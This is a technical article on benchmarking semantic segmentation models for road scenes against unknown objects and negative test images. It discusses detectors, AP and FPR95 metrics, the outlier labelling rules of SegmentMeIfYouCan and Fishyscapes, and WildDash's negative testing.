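# Testing semantic segmentation on unknown content: benchmarks and the design of negative test sets

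## Why segmentation models need tests with unknown content

Semantic segmentation models assign every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. They are used in fields such as automated driving, medical imaging and industrial inspection. No list covers everything a camera may record, and a model can output only the listed classes. It therefore gives one of those labels to an unlisted object, such as an animal on the road or a piece of lost cargo, often with high confidence. Content that belongs to a listed class is called an inlier, and all other content is called an outlier, an "anomaly" or "out-of-distribution content".

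### A closed list and a forced choice

Most road-scene models train on the class list of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defines 30 classes for annotation but drops the rare ones from the evaluation, which leaves 19. Two are for people (person and rider), six for vehicles (car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle) and three for ground (road, sidewalk, and terrain, which covers grass, soil and sand). The other eight are sky, vegetation, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. Pixels outside these 19 classes count as void, and scoring normally ignores them.

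For each pixel the network computes one number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the 19 logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j}}$$

The model assigns each pixel the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the softmax confidence. The formula has no term for "none of these". It also discards the absolute level of the logits, because only the differences between them affect the result. If "person" has a logit of 8 and the other 18 classes have 1, the confidence is 0.98. Logits of 2 and −5 give the same confidence, although the response to "person" is far weaker. An unknown object can therefore reach high confidence just because one class fits it less badly than the rest.

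Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, illustrate the failure with a tiger in a street scene. A segmentation network that was state of the art at the time labels the animal "person" with high confidence. They compare this to the blind spot in human vision, a patch of the retina without receptors that people do not notice because the brain fills the gap from its surroundings. The network likewise assigns the tiger one of its known classes, and the label map does not show that this is a guess. A vehicle would presumably brake for a "person", but the same mechanism can label a lost tyre "road".

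In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark of real photographs with unexpected objects, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note that closed-set networks tend to be overconfident on objects absent from training, so low confidence alone is not enough to locate them.

### Why ordinary accuracy misses the failure

The usual measure of a segmentation model is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, intersection over union is

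$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the pixels that the model correctly gives to the class, FP those it wrongly gives to the class, and FN those of the class that it misses. The counts run over the whole test set, and mIoU averages the result over the 19 classes.

The Cityscapes annotation rules of Cordts and colleagues put animals under a void label named "dynamic", along with luggage, chairs and movable bins. If a tiger appeared in one of the images, its pixels would therefore be left out of all three counts used to compute mIoU. A model would receive the same mIoU whether it labelled those pixels "person", labelled them "road" or flagged them as unknown. Training also ignores void pixels, so the network is never penalized for confidently assigning a label to an animal.

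Mean IoU (mIoU) on known classes cannot replace a test with unknown ones, as the results of Blum and colleagues show. They kept one network, with an mIoU of 80.3 percent on Cityscapes, and changed only how they computed a warning signal from it. On street scenes with pasted objects, average precision (a measure of outlier detection, defined below) ranged from 12.9 percent for the plain softmax confidence to 62.1 percent for a method based on the network's internal features. On photographs of small real objects, the best result, 34.3 percent, came from a retrained network whose mIoU was only 70.5 percent.

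### Outlier scores and the detectors that compute them

A test of this kind grades an outlier score instead of a label. Each pixel gets one score, which is higher when the pixel is more likely to be an outlier, and pixels that score above a threshold are flagged. Detectors differ in how they compute the score.

The simplest outlier scores reuse the softmax output. One is high when confidence in the winning class is low. Another is the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is largest when the probability is spread evenly over all classes. Neither requires retraining, but both also rise where a network is unsure about content it has trained on. Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, give as examples the border between two known objects, distant or dark parts of a scene, and class pairs such as fence and wall. A variant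 uses the largest logit before softmax, which keeps the information that normalisation discards.

Bayesian methods try to separate that ordinary ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty) from uncertainty caused by a lack of training data (epistemic uncertainty). They compute several predictions for the same pixel, either from separately trained networks (an ensemble) or from repeated passes through one network with random units switched off each time (Monte Carlo dropout). The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions. If every prediction gives "fence" and "wall" half the probability each, the difference is zero because the predictions agree, even though the pixel is ambiguous. If one prediction gives nearly all the probability to "person" and the next gives it to "car", the difference is large. The theory is attractive, but the results have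 mostly been weak. Bevandić and colleagues got poor detection from dropout and suspected that it approximates the intended distribution too crudely. Ensembles need enough memory for several networks.

Density methods use an intermediate layer of the network instead of the output layer. This layer represents each patch of the image as a vector of features, and a second model learns how the vectors of the training images are distributed. A patch whose vector is improbable under that model gets a high score. Blum and colleagues proposed one such detector, built on a normalizing flow, a type of network that can compute the probability density of its input. However, an unfamiliar road surface can look as improbable as an unfamiliar object. Chan and colleagues found that these detectors typically perform worse under domain shift, a change in conditions such as camera, weather or place that leaves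 the classes the same.

Reconstruction methods use a generative model to draw a new image from the predicted label map, then compare it with the original. If the label map has "person" in place of a tiger, the new image shows something person-like there, and the mismatch between the two images becomes the detector's score. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) note in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, that this takes several processing steps per image, which makes real-time use hard.

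Another approach is to train on examples of what to reject. Bevandić and colleagues trained a separate two-class network to distinguish driving images from more than a million ImageNet photographs, with every ImageNet pixel marked as outlier. Because some of those photographs contain cars and people, they used driving pixels as often as ImageNet pixels in training, so that most of the cars were labelled as inliers. Later methods fine-tune the segmentation network itself on pasted objects from sources such as COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Shoeb and colleagues tested one modern network on a set of small obstacles on German roads. The average precision of softmax entropy was 36.9 percent without such auxiliary outlier data and 85.4 percent with it, while mIoU fell by about 2 points. They also warn that a detector may learn the outliers it trained on and little beyond them.

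Many recent detectors build on Mask2Former, a network that outputs a set of masks, each with class probabilities, instead of classifying each pixel separately. Multiplying each mask by its probability for class $k$ and summing over the masks gives each pixel a total $q_k$. The detector RbA ("rejected by all") uses the score $-\sum_k \tanh(q_k)$. A pixel strongly assigned to a known class gets a clearly negative score, while a pixel assigned to none scores near zero, the highest possible score. Different families of detection methods can be freely combined. For example, RbA performs better with auxiliary outlier data than without it.

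The newest detectors use vision-language models such as CLIP, which place images and text in a common feature space, so that the similarity between an image region and a phrase can be measured directly. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) combines this similarity with the segmentation output to suppress false alarms. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) adds each new class to the list of known ones without first collecting several examples of it.

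### Reading average precision and FPR95

Nearly every comparison of these detectors reports average precision (AP, also written AuPRC), the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. A detector flags the pixels that score above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are outliers, and recall is the share of all outlier pixels that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. A higher AP is better. Random scores give an AP equal to the share of outlier pixels in the test set, so this baseline differs between test sets.

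FPR95 is the share of inlier pixels that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the outlier pixels. Lower is better, and random scores give 95 percent. On a two-megapixel street image made up almost entirely of inliers, an FPR95 of 15 percent means about 300,000 wrongly flagged pixels.

Chan and colleagues published the following values in 2021 for RoadAnomaly21, their set of 100 photographs from the web. Each row covers one approach.

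| Detector | Source of the score | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Softmax confidence | 28.0 | 72.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Bayesian uncertainty | 28.9 | 69.5 |
| Embedding density | Feature density | 37.5 | 70.8 |
| Image resynthesis | Reconstruction | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Maximized entropy | Auxiliary outlier data | 85.5 | 15.0 |

Outliers make up about 14 percent of the scored pixels in this set, so the softmax baseline does only twice as well as chance. Results have since improved a lot. On the companion set of road obstacles, maximized entropy reaches an AP of 85.1 percent and an FPR95 of 0.8 percent. In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues list RbA at 95.1 percent and 0.08 percent on the same set, and they consider the available benchmarks saturated.

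The two columns can rank detectors differently. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) compares detectors on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 images. The paper's best detector has an AP of 50.0 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for PEBAL, an earlier method. But at 95 percent recall, it wrongly flags 61.6 percent of the inlier pixels, while PEBAL flags 44.6 percent. Which is better depends on how many misses the user can accept.

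The term "negative image" causes confusion. It means a test image that lies wholly outside the task, such as an indoor photograph in a test of a road-scene model. But in the formulas above, outlier pixels are the positive class because the detector has to find them, so every pixel in a negative image counts as positive. If every pixel in a test set were an outlier, precision would be 1 at every threshold and any detector would score an AP of 100 percent. FPR95 would be undefined because there would be no inlier pixels to count.

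### Known and unknown objects, known and unknown settings

Bevandić and colleagues distinguish two ways an image can depart from the training data. It can contain objects foreign to Cityscapes, such as animals and water, or it can show familiar objects in configurations that the training images lack, such as a pedestrian lying on the ground. This suggests sorting test content in a grid, by whether the object belongs to a listed class and by whether its surroundings and position resemble those in training.

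| | Known setting | Unknown setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Known object** | A car in its lane | A fallen tree across the road |
| **Unknown object** | A bear in a residential street | A bathtub in an indoor photograph |

Ordinary accuracy tests for a driving model cover the classes it was trained on, such as cars. Most outlier benchmarks test unknown objects in otherwise familiar scenes. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) gives the example of a bear. An image of a bathtub in a bathroom is a different case, because both the object and its surroundings fall outside the model's class list.

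A fallen tree is a difficult case because its class, vegetation, is known and only its position is unusual. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) calls it an obstacle rather than an anomaly for this reason. By the definition of an outlier, the tree is an inlier and "vegetation" is the correct label. A detector that flags it has therefore made an error by that definition, even though the warning may help the driver.

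The grid sorts individual objects, not whole images. An indoor photograph may contain a bathtub and also a person, who belongs to a listed class and sits in the same cell as the tree. The grid also has no place for fog, darkness or a different camera, which can change how everything in the image looks. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) likewise lists domain shift separately from the "contextual anomaly", its term for a known object in an unusual location.

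## Deciding which content counts as an outlier

Anyone who builds a test set must first write a rule that labels every pixel as inlier, outlier or void. This rule determines what counts as an error. If a street light is an outlier, a detector that gives it a low outlier score has missed it. If it is an inlier, a high score is a false alarm, and if it is void, its score doesn't affect the result.

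There is no standard rule for which content counts as an outlier. Shoeb and colleagues use "anomaly" for a rare instance of a known class, such as an odd type of vehicle, and "out-of-distribution" for objects from unknown categories. Chan and colleagues use "anomaly" for objects outside the known classes and explicitly exclude a car in a novel colour. Two papers can therefore both report anomaly scores but for different tasks.

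### Anomalies and obstacles

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two main test sets, which define outliers differently. In RoadAnomaly21, an anomaly is an object that fits none of the training classes, and it may appear anywhere in the image, such as an elephant in a field beside the road. In RoadObstacle21, an obstacle is anything on the road that makes it undrivable, including objects from known classes, such as a car parked across the lane.

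The argument for the anomaly definition is that every label the network can give such an object is wrong, so flagging it is the only correct response. But Chan and colleagues argue that the void regions of datasets such as Cityscapes are not strictly new, because the network saw them during training, and that some classes, such as cars, vans and rickshaws, have fuzzy borders. The obstacle definition avoids both problems because annotators only have to decide whether a vehicle could drive there. It also suits driving, where the system must check that the road ahead is clear of objects of any kind.

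The drawback is that everything off the road becomes void. Subtracting the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues publish from 100 percent leaves about 61 percent void in RoadObstacle21 and 4 percent in RoadAnomaly21. A detector could raise a false alarm on every building in RoadObstacle21 without lowering its score. The definition also allows methods that work only on roads. One of them, road inpainting, redraws patches of road from their surroundings and compares them with the original. Chan and colleagues ran it only on obstacle data.

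In practice, RoadObstacle21 contains only obstacles that also count as anomalies, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. A high score is therefore no evidence that a detector would warn of a known object, such as a motorcycle lying in the lane. Whether tree stumps are anomalies is debatable, since Cityscapes has a class for vegetation.

### Objects at the edge of a class

Under the RoadAnomaly21 labelling policy, annotators mark a region as an anomaly if they cannot clearly assign it to a Cityscapes class, but mark ambiguous cases as void. These instructions conflict for rickshaws, which Chan and colleagues counted as anomalies. When they split the results by object type, the specialised outlier detectors did worse on vehicles, a group that includes rickshaws, jet skis and carriages, than on other objects. They conclude that these vehicles are hard to detect. The labels may also lower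 the scores, because a detector is penalised for treating a rickshaw as a kind of car, even though that classification is defensible.

Broad class names make it harder to decide which content counts as an outlier. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced the CAOS benchmark, which combines simulated street scenes (StreetHazards) with photographs (BDD-Anomaly). One of the 12 training classes in StreetHazards is "vehicle", yet the outliers in its test images include fire trucks, military trucks and motorcycles. These labels make sense only if "vehicle" means the types that appear in the simulated training towns, and an annotator cannot tell that from the class name.

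Lost and Found, a 2016 dataset of small road hazards, marks some people as hazards but not others. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer et al., 2023) lists humans among the dataset's object categories, next to random hazards and "emotional hazards" such as animals and toys. A child on the road is an obstacle, but a model trained on Cityscapes should still label the child "person".

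Such labels can badly distort FPR95. Suppose a tenth of the outlier pixels belong to a child, and a detector correctly gives them the same low scores as other pedestrian pixels. Even if the detector finds every other outlier pixel, it must lower its threshold until it flags half of the child's pixels to reach the required 95 percent. It will then also flag about half of all pedestrian pixels.

For their version of the data, Blum and colleagues dropped the sequences in which the hazard is a child or a bicycle. Chan and colleagues did the same for the test images and also removed invalid annotations, which cut the set from 1,203 images to 1,043.

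A test set can also avoid ambiguity through its choice of images. Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, kept only images in which all known and unknown content was clear. Their benchmark, ADE-OoD, therefore has cleaner labels but cannot test how a detector handles borderline objects.

### What void hides

Street lights, water and mountains are outliers if the only criterion is being outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. Chan and colleagues label them void because they are not the main anomalies of interest in a street scene. Similarly, in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Blum and colleagues treat the lost objects as outliers and all other content outside the Cityscapes classes as void. *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) describes this void content as objects that are neither in the known classes nor unexpected. In practice,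 an outlier therefore has to be both outside the class list and unexpected. Deciding what is unexpected takes judgement, so benchmark makers should publish the content they exempt.

Changing the list of known classes can change which objects count as outliers. ADE-OoD's 150 known classes, which include streetlight and river, come from ADE20k, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes. A street light that is void in RoadAnomaly21 is therefore an inlier in ADE-OoD.

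Void regions in the training images make it unclear whether some objects count as outliers. Chan and colleagues describe an anomaly in one place as an object that cannot be seen in the Cityscapes data, and in another as an object that fits no class definition. A suitcase meets only the second description, because luggage appears in the Cityscapes training images but is labelled void. When Blum and colleagues pasted objects into Cityscapes images for Fishyscapes Static, they excluded the original void pixels from scoring because these could be borderline cases.

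Void regions might seem a convenient sample of unknown content for training a detector. Blum and colleagues tried this by adding void as an extra output class and using its probability as the outlier score. Chan and colleagues later compared this void classifier with plain softmax confidence on four test sets:

| Test set | Void classifier, AP (%) | Softmax confidence, AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 36.8 | 28.0 |
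| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 11.7 | 5.6 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 9.2 | 15.7 |
| Lost and Found, without known objects | 4.4 | 30.1 |

The comparison is imperfect because the softmax scores come from a stronger segmentation network. Still, the void classifier is clearly worse on both obstacle sets, so void regions are at best an unreliable stand-in for unknown objects. Hendrycks and colleagues got a similar result with the "background" class in CAOS. Scoring outliers by the probability of this class gave a lower AP than softmax confidence on both parts of the benchmark, with 4.5 against 6.6 percent on StreetHazards and 1.1 against 3.7 percent on BDD-Anomaly.

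### Withholding known classes

A researcher can make a known class unknown by leaving it out of training, instead of searching for unknown objects. Hendrycks and colleagues built BDD-Anomaly this way from BDD100K, a set of American driving images with 18 classes. They chose motorcycle, train and bicycle as outliers and moved every image that shows one of them into the test set, which left 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing.

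The method uses existing pixel labels, and the outliers are real objects photographed in place. A researcher can also run a controlled comparison by training the same network with and without the bicycle class and measuring how much the outlier score on bicycles changes.

However, the test is valid only for networks trained on the reduced data. Chan and colleagues left BDD-Anomaly out of their experiments because all three classes appear in Cityscapes, which most segmentation models are trained on. They also found inlier objects mislabeled as trains or bicycles and therefore counted as outliers.

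Withheld classes also differ from real surprises. A bicycle is common in traffic and usually appears where road users expect it, unlike a bathtub on a motorway. Bogdoll and colleagues call withheld objects "hypothetical anomalies". Some withheld classes closely resemble a class that remains in training, as a train resembles a bus. Vistas-NP, a test set of 11,167 images, avoids such pairs by withholding all classes of humans. But nobody would deploy a driving model that had never learned to recognise people, so the test provides little information about deployed models.

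Removing images is not always practical. *GOSS* (2022) withholds car, truck and bus from Cityscapes, and presumably few street scenes would remain without them. The paper keeps all the images and labels the pixels of these vehicles as void. The training images therefore contain thousands of unlabeled cars. This tests whether the network can reject an object that appeared in training without a label, which may be easier or harder than rejecting something new. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) likewise deletes the labels of some object classes from COCO, in three versions that treat 5, 10 and 20 percent of classes as unknown.

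### What "unseen" means for a pretrained network

Most current detectors start from a backbone pretrained on other data. The backbone is the part of a network that turns an image into features. If the pretraining data came from the web, the backbone has almost certainly been trained on images of elephants, sofas and tractors, even though these objects are outliers for a model with the Cityscapes class list.

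Some detectors depend on a decision about which content counts as an outlier. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts with a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and checks suspicious patches with CLIP. If CLIP confirms that a patch is anomalous, its pixels get a score of 0.99. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) describes a more general method that compares an image with text prompts for both known and outlier classes. The image counts as an outlier if it matches the known prompts weakly or the outlier prompts strongly. The prompts can include names of objects that the segmentation model has no label for.

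On one view, content can count as an outlier even if it appeared in the training data, because novelty is relative to the label list. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) defines the task this way, as deciding whether a sample belongs to a set of candidate categories. This definition is also practical for benchmarks. Chan and colleagues let participants choose their own network and training data, so if "unseen" meant absent from all training data, each entry would need its own ground truth.

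Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, reject this view for large vision-language models. They argue that these models have no closed list of categories and that outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data, so nobody can verify that a category is new. They propose judging content by how well a model has learned it. An object is an outlier if it is only incidental to the scene or appears in an unusual form, even when its category is common.

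To find such cases, they use models trained to match images with text. The score these models give to an image $x$ and a concept $c$ rises with their pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,c) = \log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

The score is high when the image and the concept occur together more often than by chance. An object that is in the image but gets a weak score becomes a candidate outlier. Candidates that several models agree on form the hard part of the benchmark, and those they disagree on form the easier part. After a human check and random sampling, about 40,000 yes-or-no questions remain.

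The approach suits a model that answers open questions, but it would change what a segmentation benchmark measures. A half-hidden car could count as an outlier even though "car" is the correct label. The test set would also depend on the models used to select it, which might have different weaknesses from the detector under test.

The evidence that pretraining makes outliers easier to detect is mixed, and much of it comes from image classification. *In or Out?* (2023) tested classifiers on outlier classes with and without a counterpart in ImageNet-21k, a large pretraining set. Most models did better on the classes with a counterpart, but the paper cautions that the two groups differ in size (9 and 55 classes) and difficulty. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) got its strongest detectors from ImageNet-21k pretraining, while CLIP pretraining often brought little or no gain over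 the much smaller ImageNet-1k. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) found that recent CLIP-based detectors struggled to varying degrees on three new benchmarks.

Pretraining on a very large collection of photographs does not by itself solve outlier segmentation. Shoeb and colleagues tested a network with a pretrained DINOv2 encoder, both with and without auxiliary outlier data. Without that data, softmax entropy reached an AP of only 42.7 percent on RoadObstacle21.

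For a segmentation test, the label list is the better basis for the ground truth, because it determines whether the model's label can be correct. Pretraining affects how far a result generalises. If a CLIP-based detector flags an elephant, this shows that it can reject an object outside the 19 classes, but not that it could reject something absent from the web.

### A labelling rule with five examples

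The following rule uses the class list for the ground truth and records prior exposure separately.

1. Before collecting images, fix the class list, a written definition of each class, and a list of exempt background content such as street lights, water and mountains.
2. If an object fits a class definition, label it inlier, whatever its colour, condition or position.
3. If the definitions do not settle the question, label it void. More than one person should check these cases (Chan and colleagues had at least three people review every image).
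4. If the object is clearly outside the class list, label it void if it is exempt and outlier if it is not.
5. For each outlier, note whether it appears in void regions of the training images and whether the pretraining data are known to contain it.

A test for road obstacles needs a separate set of labels, in which every object on the drivable road is an obstacle and everything off the road is void. For a model trained on Cityscapes, the two sets of labels come out as follows:

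| Object | By class list | As road obstacle | Reason for the class-list label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child running across the lane | Inlier | Obstacle | Fits "person" |
| Suitcase in the lane | Outlier | Obstacle | Fits no class; note that luggage occurs in Cityscapes as void |
| Rickshaw in the lane | Void | Obstacle | Unclear whether it counts as a car |
| Street light beside the road | Void | Void | Exempt background |
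| Elephant in a field | Outlier | Void | Fits no class |

Anyone who wants a rickshaw to count as an outlier, as in RoadAnomaly21, should exclude three-wheeled vehicles from the definition of "car" before labelling starts.

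## Testing with whole images from outside the task

To label outliers object by object, annotators must outline and judge each one. A simpler test gives the model whole images from outside its task, such as an aquarium or a frame of camera noise. *WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) brought this idea into a public segmentation benchmark under the name negative testing. The benchmark is a collection of difficult driving scenes from dashcam videos, and 15 of the 156 images in its first set are negative images.

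### The risk analysis behind WildDash

Zendel and colleagues started with a list of hazards and then looked for images that showed them. They took the list from CV-HAZOP, a public checklist of more than 1,000 generic hazards for computer vision, such as glare and blur. They defined the task as giving each pixel one label from a list close to that of Cityscapes, in an image taken facing forward from a vehicle, roughly as the driver sees the road. They dropped most hazards that involve change over time, because the task uses single images, and reworded the rest for street scenes. They then grouped these into ten kinds of hazard, which the ordinary test images cover.

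The written definition of the task also determines which images count as negative. Zendel and colleagues argue that a safe system must recognise when it can't give a reliable result, but they found no existing benchmark that tested this. On Cityscapes, for example, an image containing only void would not count towards the score.

### Fifteen negative images and a lenient scoring rule

The 15 images fall into three groups of five:

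| Group | Images |
|---|---|
| Altered valid scenes | Road scenes with swapped colour channels, in black and white, upside down, with inverted colours, and cut up and rearranged |
| Abstract images and noise | A white wall in close-up, digital reception noise, analogue reception noise, a black frame with an error message, sensor noise on black |
| Out-of-scope images | A cloudy sky, an anthill in close-up, an indoor group photo, an aquarium, a road scene made of toys |

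The obvious scoring rule would accept void and count every other output as an error. Zendel and colleagues considered it too crude, because some of these images still contain things with a correct label. A car in an upside-down street is still a car. They therefore accept either answer. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's output at pixel $i$ and $y_i^*$ is the best label a person could give it, the output is correct when

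$$\hat{y}_i \in \{\text{void},\ y_i^*\}$$

Void is the only correct label where no class fits, as in pure noise. According to the WildDash FAQ, the rule applies to each pixel separately, so a model may label half of an upside-down street and reject the rest. On ordinary images void counts as wrong, so a model that rejected everything would make no mistakes on the negative images but get every scored pixel of the driving scenes wrong. The rules forbid participants from picking out the negative images by hand but allow software to detect them from their content.

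Zendel and colleagues trained the same network on three sets of road images and measured its mIoU:

| Training images | WildDash benchmark (%) | Negative images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Part of Mapillary Vistas, about the size of Cityscapes | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| All public images of Mapillary Vistas | 29.8 | 27.4 |

Mapillary Vistas is a large set of street images from around the world. Training networks on all of it more than doubled their score on negative images, but the paper describes no way for them to output void. The gain probably came from better labels on the altered scenes. A high score under this rule can therefore reflect good recognition, good rejection or both.

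The networks were clearly less confident on altered and out-of-scope images, and Zendel and colleagues suggest using this lower confidence to suppress the labels. They don't make the same claim for the abstract images, where noise and fine texture biased predictions towards classes with a similar appearance.

### What WildDash 2 changed

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) introduced WildDash 2, which has a hidden benchmark set of 776 images, 144 of them negative. Its predecessor had only 15 negative images, so one failure could move the score by several points. The added negative images include drone footage, abstract paintings of driving scenes, large image errors and an indoor volleyball match.

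WildDash 2 also extends negative testing to panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates individual objects, such as one car from the next. The metric is panoptic quality (PQ). A predicted segment matches an annotated segment of the same class if their intersection over union exceeds 0.5, and

$$\mathrm{PQ} = \frac{\sum_{\text{matches}} \mathrm{IoU}}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}$$

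where TP counts the matches, FP the predicted segments without a match and FN the annotated segments without one. For each negative image, the annotators prepare a best-effort segmentation. A predicted object that matches it earns credit as usual. Where the model outputs void, the scoring program fills in the best-effort annotation, so rejection also raises the score.

Zendel and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that ordinary metrics give a model that always guesses an advantage over a cautious one, because a guess may be right, whereas a pixel left unlabelled never adds to the score. Their two baseline models reached a PQ of 17.1 and 21.1 percent on the negative images, compared with 37.6 and 42.2 percent on the benchmark overall.

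WildDash still offered the benchmark in August 2026, but there is little sign of activity. The last entry in the site's changelog is the launch of the WildDash 2 beta in June 2020. In April 2026 its panoptic leaderboard listed three entries, with a PQ of 11.2 to 15.1 percent on negative images and 28.2 to 32.4 percent on ordinary ones. One entry has the name suffix that the site prescribed for a 2020 competition, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to current networks. Semantic segmentation has a separate track.

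### How altered scenes affect average precision

In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues used the original 156 images to compare outlier detectors. They replaced the lenient rule with a strict one that counts every pixel of a negative image as an outlier and every pixel of the other 141 images as an inlier. They computed average precision twice because they doubted that the five altered scenes could be clearly told apart from ordinary ones.

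| Detector | AP without altered scenes (%) | AP with altered scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 17.62 | 19.29 |
| Segmentation model also trained on indoor scenes | 69.19 | 54.71 |
| Separate detector trained against ImageNet | 96.24 | 71.43 |

The model in the middle row learned road and indoor classes together, and a pixel counts as an outlier when an indoor class fits it best. All three detectors had WildDash validation images in their training data, which helped a great deal. When the ImageNet detector's only road images came from Cityscapes, it classified all WildDash images as outliers, so it reached only 32.11 percent without the altered scenes.

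Softmax confidence does worse relative to chance when the altered scenes are added, even though its AP rises. If all images have the same size, random scores would give an AP of 6.6 percent with 10 negative images among 151, and 9.6 percent with 15 among 156. Softmax falls from 2.7 times this baseline to 2.0 times.

The other two detectors perform worse because they classify most of the altered scenes as ordinary road images. A black-and-white street still looks more like a driving scene than like an ImageNet photograph, and an upside-down street does not resemble any indoor class.

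To estimate the expected loss, suppose a detector ranks the ten other negative images above everything else and scores the altered scenes like ordinary ones. Precision stays at 1 until the detector has found two thirds of the outlier pixels, which contributes 0.67 to the area under the curve. The remaining third is scattered among 141 ordinary images and adds only about 0.07. The AP is therefore about 74 percent, close to the measured 71.43. The curve that Bevandić and colleagues plotted has the same shape, high and level at first and then dropping suddenly.

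The altered scenes don't belong in such a test because they don't meet the definition of an outlier, since a car without colour still fits the class "car". They cause no problem under the original WildDash rule, which gives full credit for a correct label, but they do when a benchmark uses the images without that rule.

A detector should arguably still warn about some altered scenes. On the upside-down image, Zendel and colleagues saw the network confuse road and sky near the top edge, because it had learned where each usually appears. Every pixel in that image is an inlier, yet the network's labels are unreliable. To test for such faults, a test builder can keep altered scenes as a separate set and score whether the detector flags the pixels that the segmentation model gets wrong.

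### Why success on whole images does not carry over to objects

Whole-image tests don't measure whether a detector can locate unknown objects within an image. A detector that computes one score per image and copies it to every pixel could reach an AP of 100 percent on the WildDash images, because each image is either all inlier or all outlier. Yet it would give a cow on a road the same score as the asphalt around it.

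The 2018 results suggest that the problem is real. Bevandić and colleagues also tested their detectors on road scenes with large pasted animals and on eight Vistas photographs of real animals. Chance level differs from column to column, so the comparison runs down each column:

| Detector | Whole images, without altered scenes (AP, %) | Large pasted animals (AP, %) | Real animals (AP, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
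| Softmax confidence | 17.62 | 34.27 | 6.79 |
| Trained on whole ImageNet photographs | 96.24 | 24.46 | 4.59 |
| Trained on ImageNet objects, some pasted into road scenes | 68.59 | 87.87 | 25.61 |

The best detector on whole images does worse than plain softmax confidence on both kinds of animal. Eight photographs are too few for a precise ranking, but the 369 images with large pasted animals show the same pattern. The last row also differs in its road images, which came from Vistas instead of Cityscapes and WildDash.

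In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) built a network with two outputs on shared features. One output assigns each pixel to one of the 19 classes, and the other gives the probability that the pixel is an outlier. They trained the network on road images from Vistas, with ImageNet photographs as examples of outliers. For the whole-image test, they mixed WildDash validation images with photographs from LSUN, a large scene collection, so that each source contributed the same number of pixels. For the object test, they pasted animals into the WildDash images.

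| Outlier examples in training | Pasted into road scenes | AP on pasted animals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet photographs | No | 2.94 |
| Full ImageNet photographs | Yes | 45.96 |
| Only the main object of each photograph | Yes | 46.83 |

All three variants exceeded 99 percent AP on whole outlier images. Chance AP on these images is 50 percent, far higher than on the pasted animals, so the gap between 99 and 46 percent is partly due to the different test sets. The rise from 2.94 to 45.96 percent is not, because both numbers come from the same images and only the pasting changed.

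Bevandić and colleagues attribute the failure to training without pasting, where every image is either wholly inlier or wholly outlier and none contains a border between the two. The network can then reach a low training error by classifying the scene as a whole and applying the result to every pixel. A dog on a road gets a low outlier score because the whole image looks like a road scene. In the 2019 training, outlier content is shrunk to 5 percent of the road image and pasted at a random position, so the network makes errors unless it scores that region differently from its surroundings.

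Labelling whole images can penalise a detector for finding unexpected objects. Some ordinary WildDash images contain animals on the road, the closest cases in the test to a real surprise. The 2018 evaluation counted those pixels as inliers, so a detector that flagged them would have lost precision. Bevandić and colleagues considered such pixels too rare to affect their conclusions, which is plausible for 141 images.

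The WildDash test has no outlier objects in known scenes, and this also influenced the design of a detector. In 2019 Bevandić and colleagues compared several backbones and found a trade-off between segmenting known classes and detecting pasted animals. A smaller version of their network reached an AP of 55.84 percent on the animals, compared with 46.83 percent for the one they chose, which had the better mIoU (47.37 against 44.75 percent). They gave the lack of such objects in the test as the reason for their choice.

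### Covered lenses and faulty cameras

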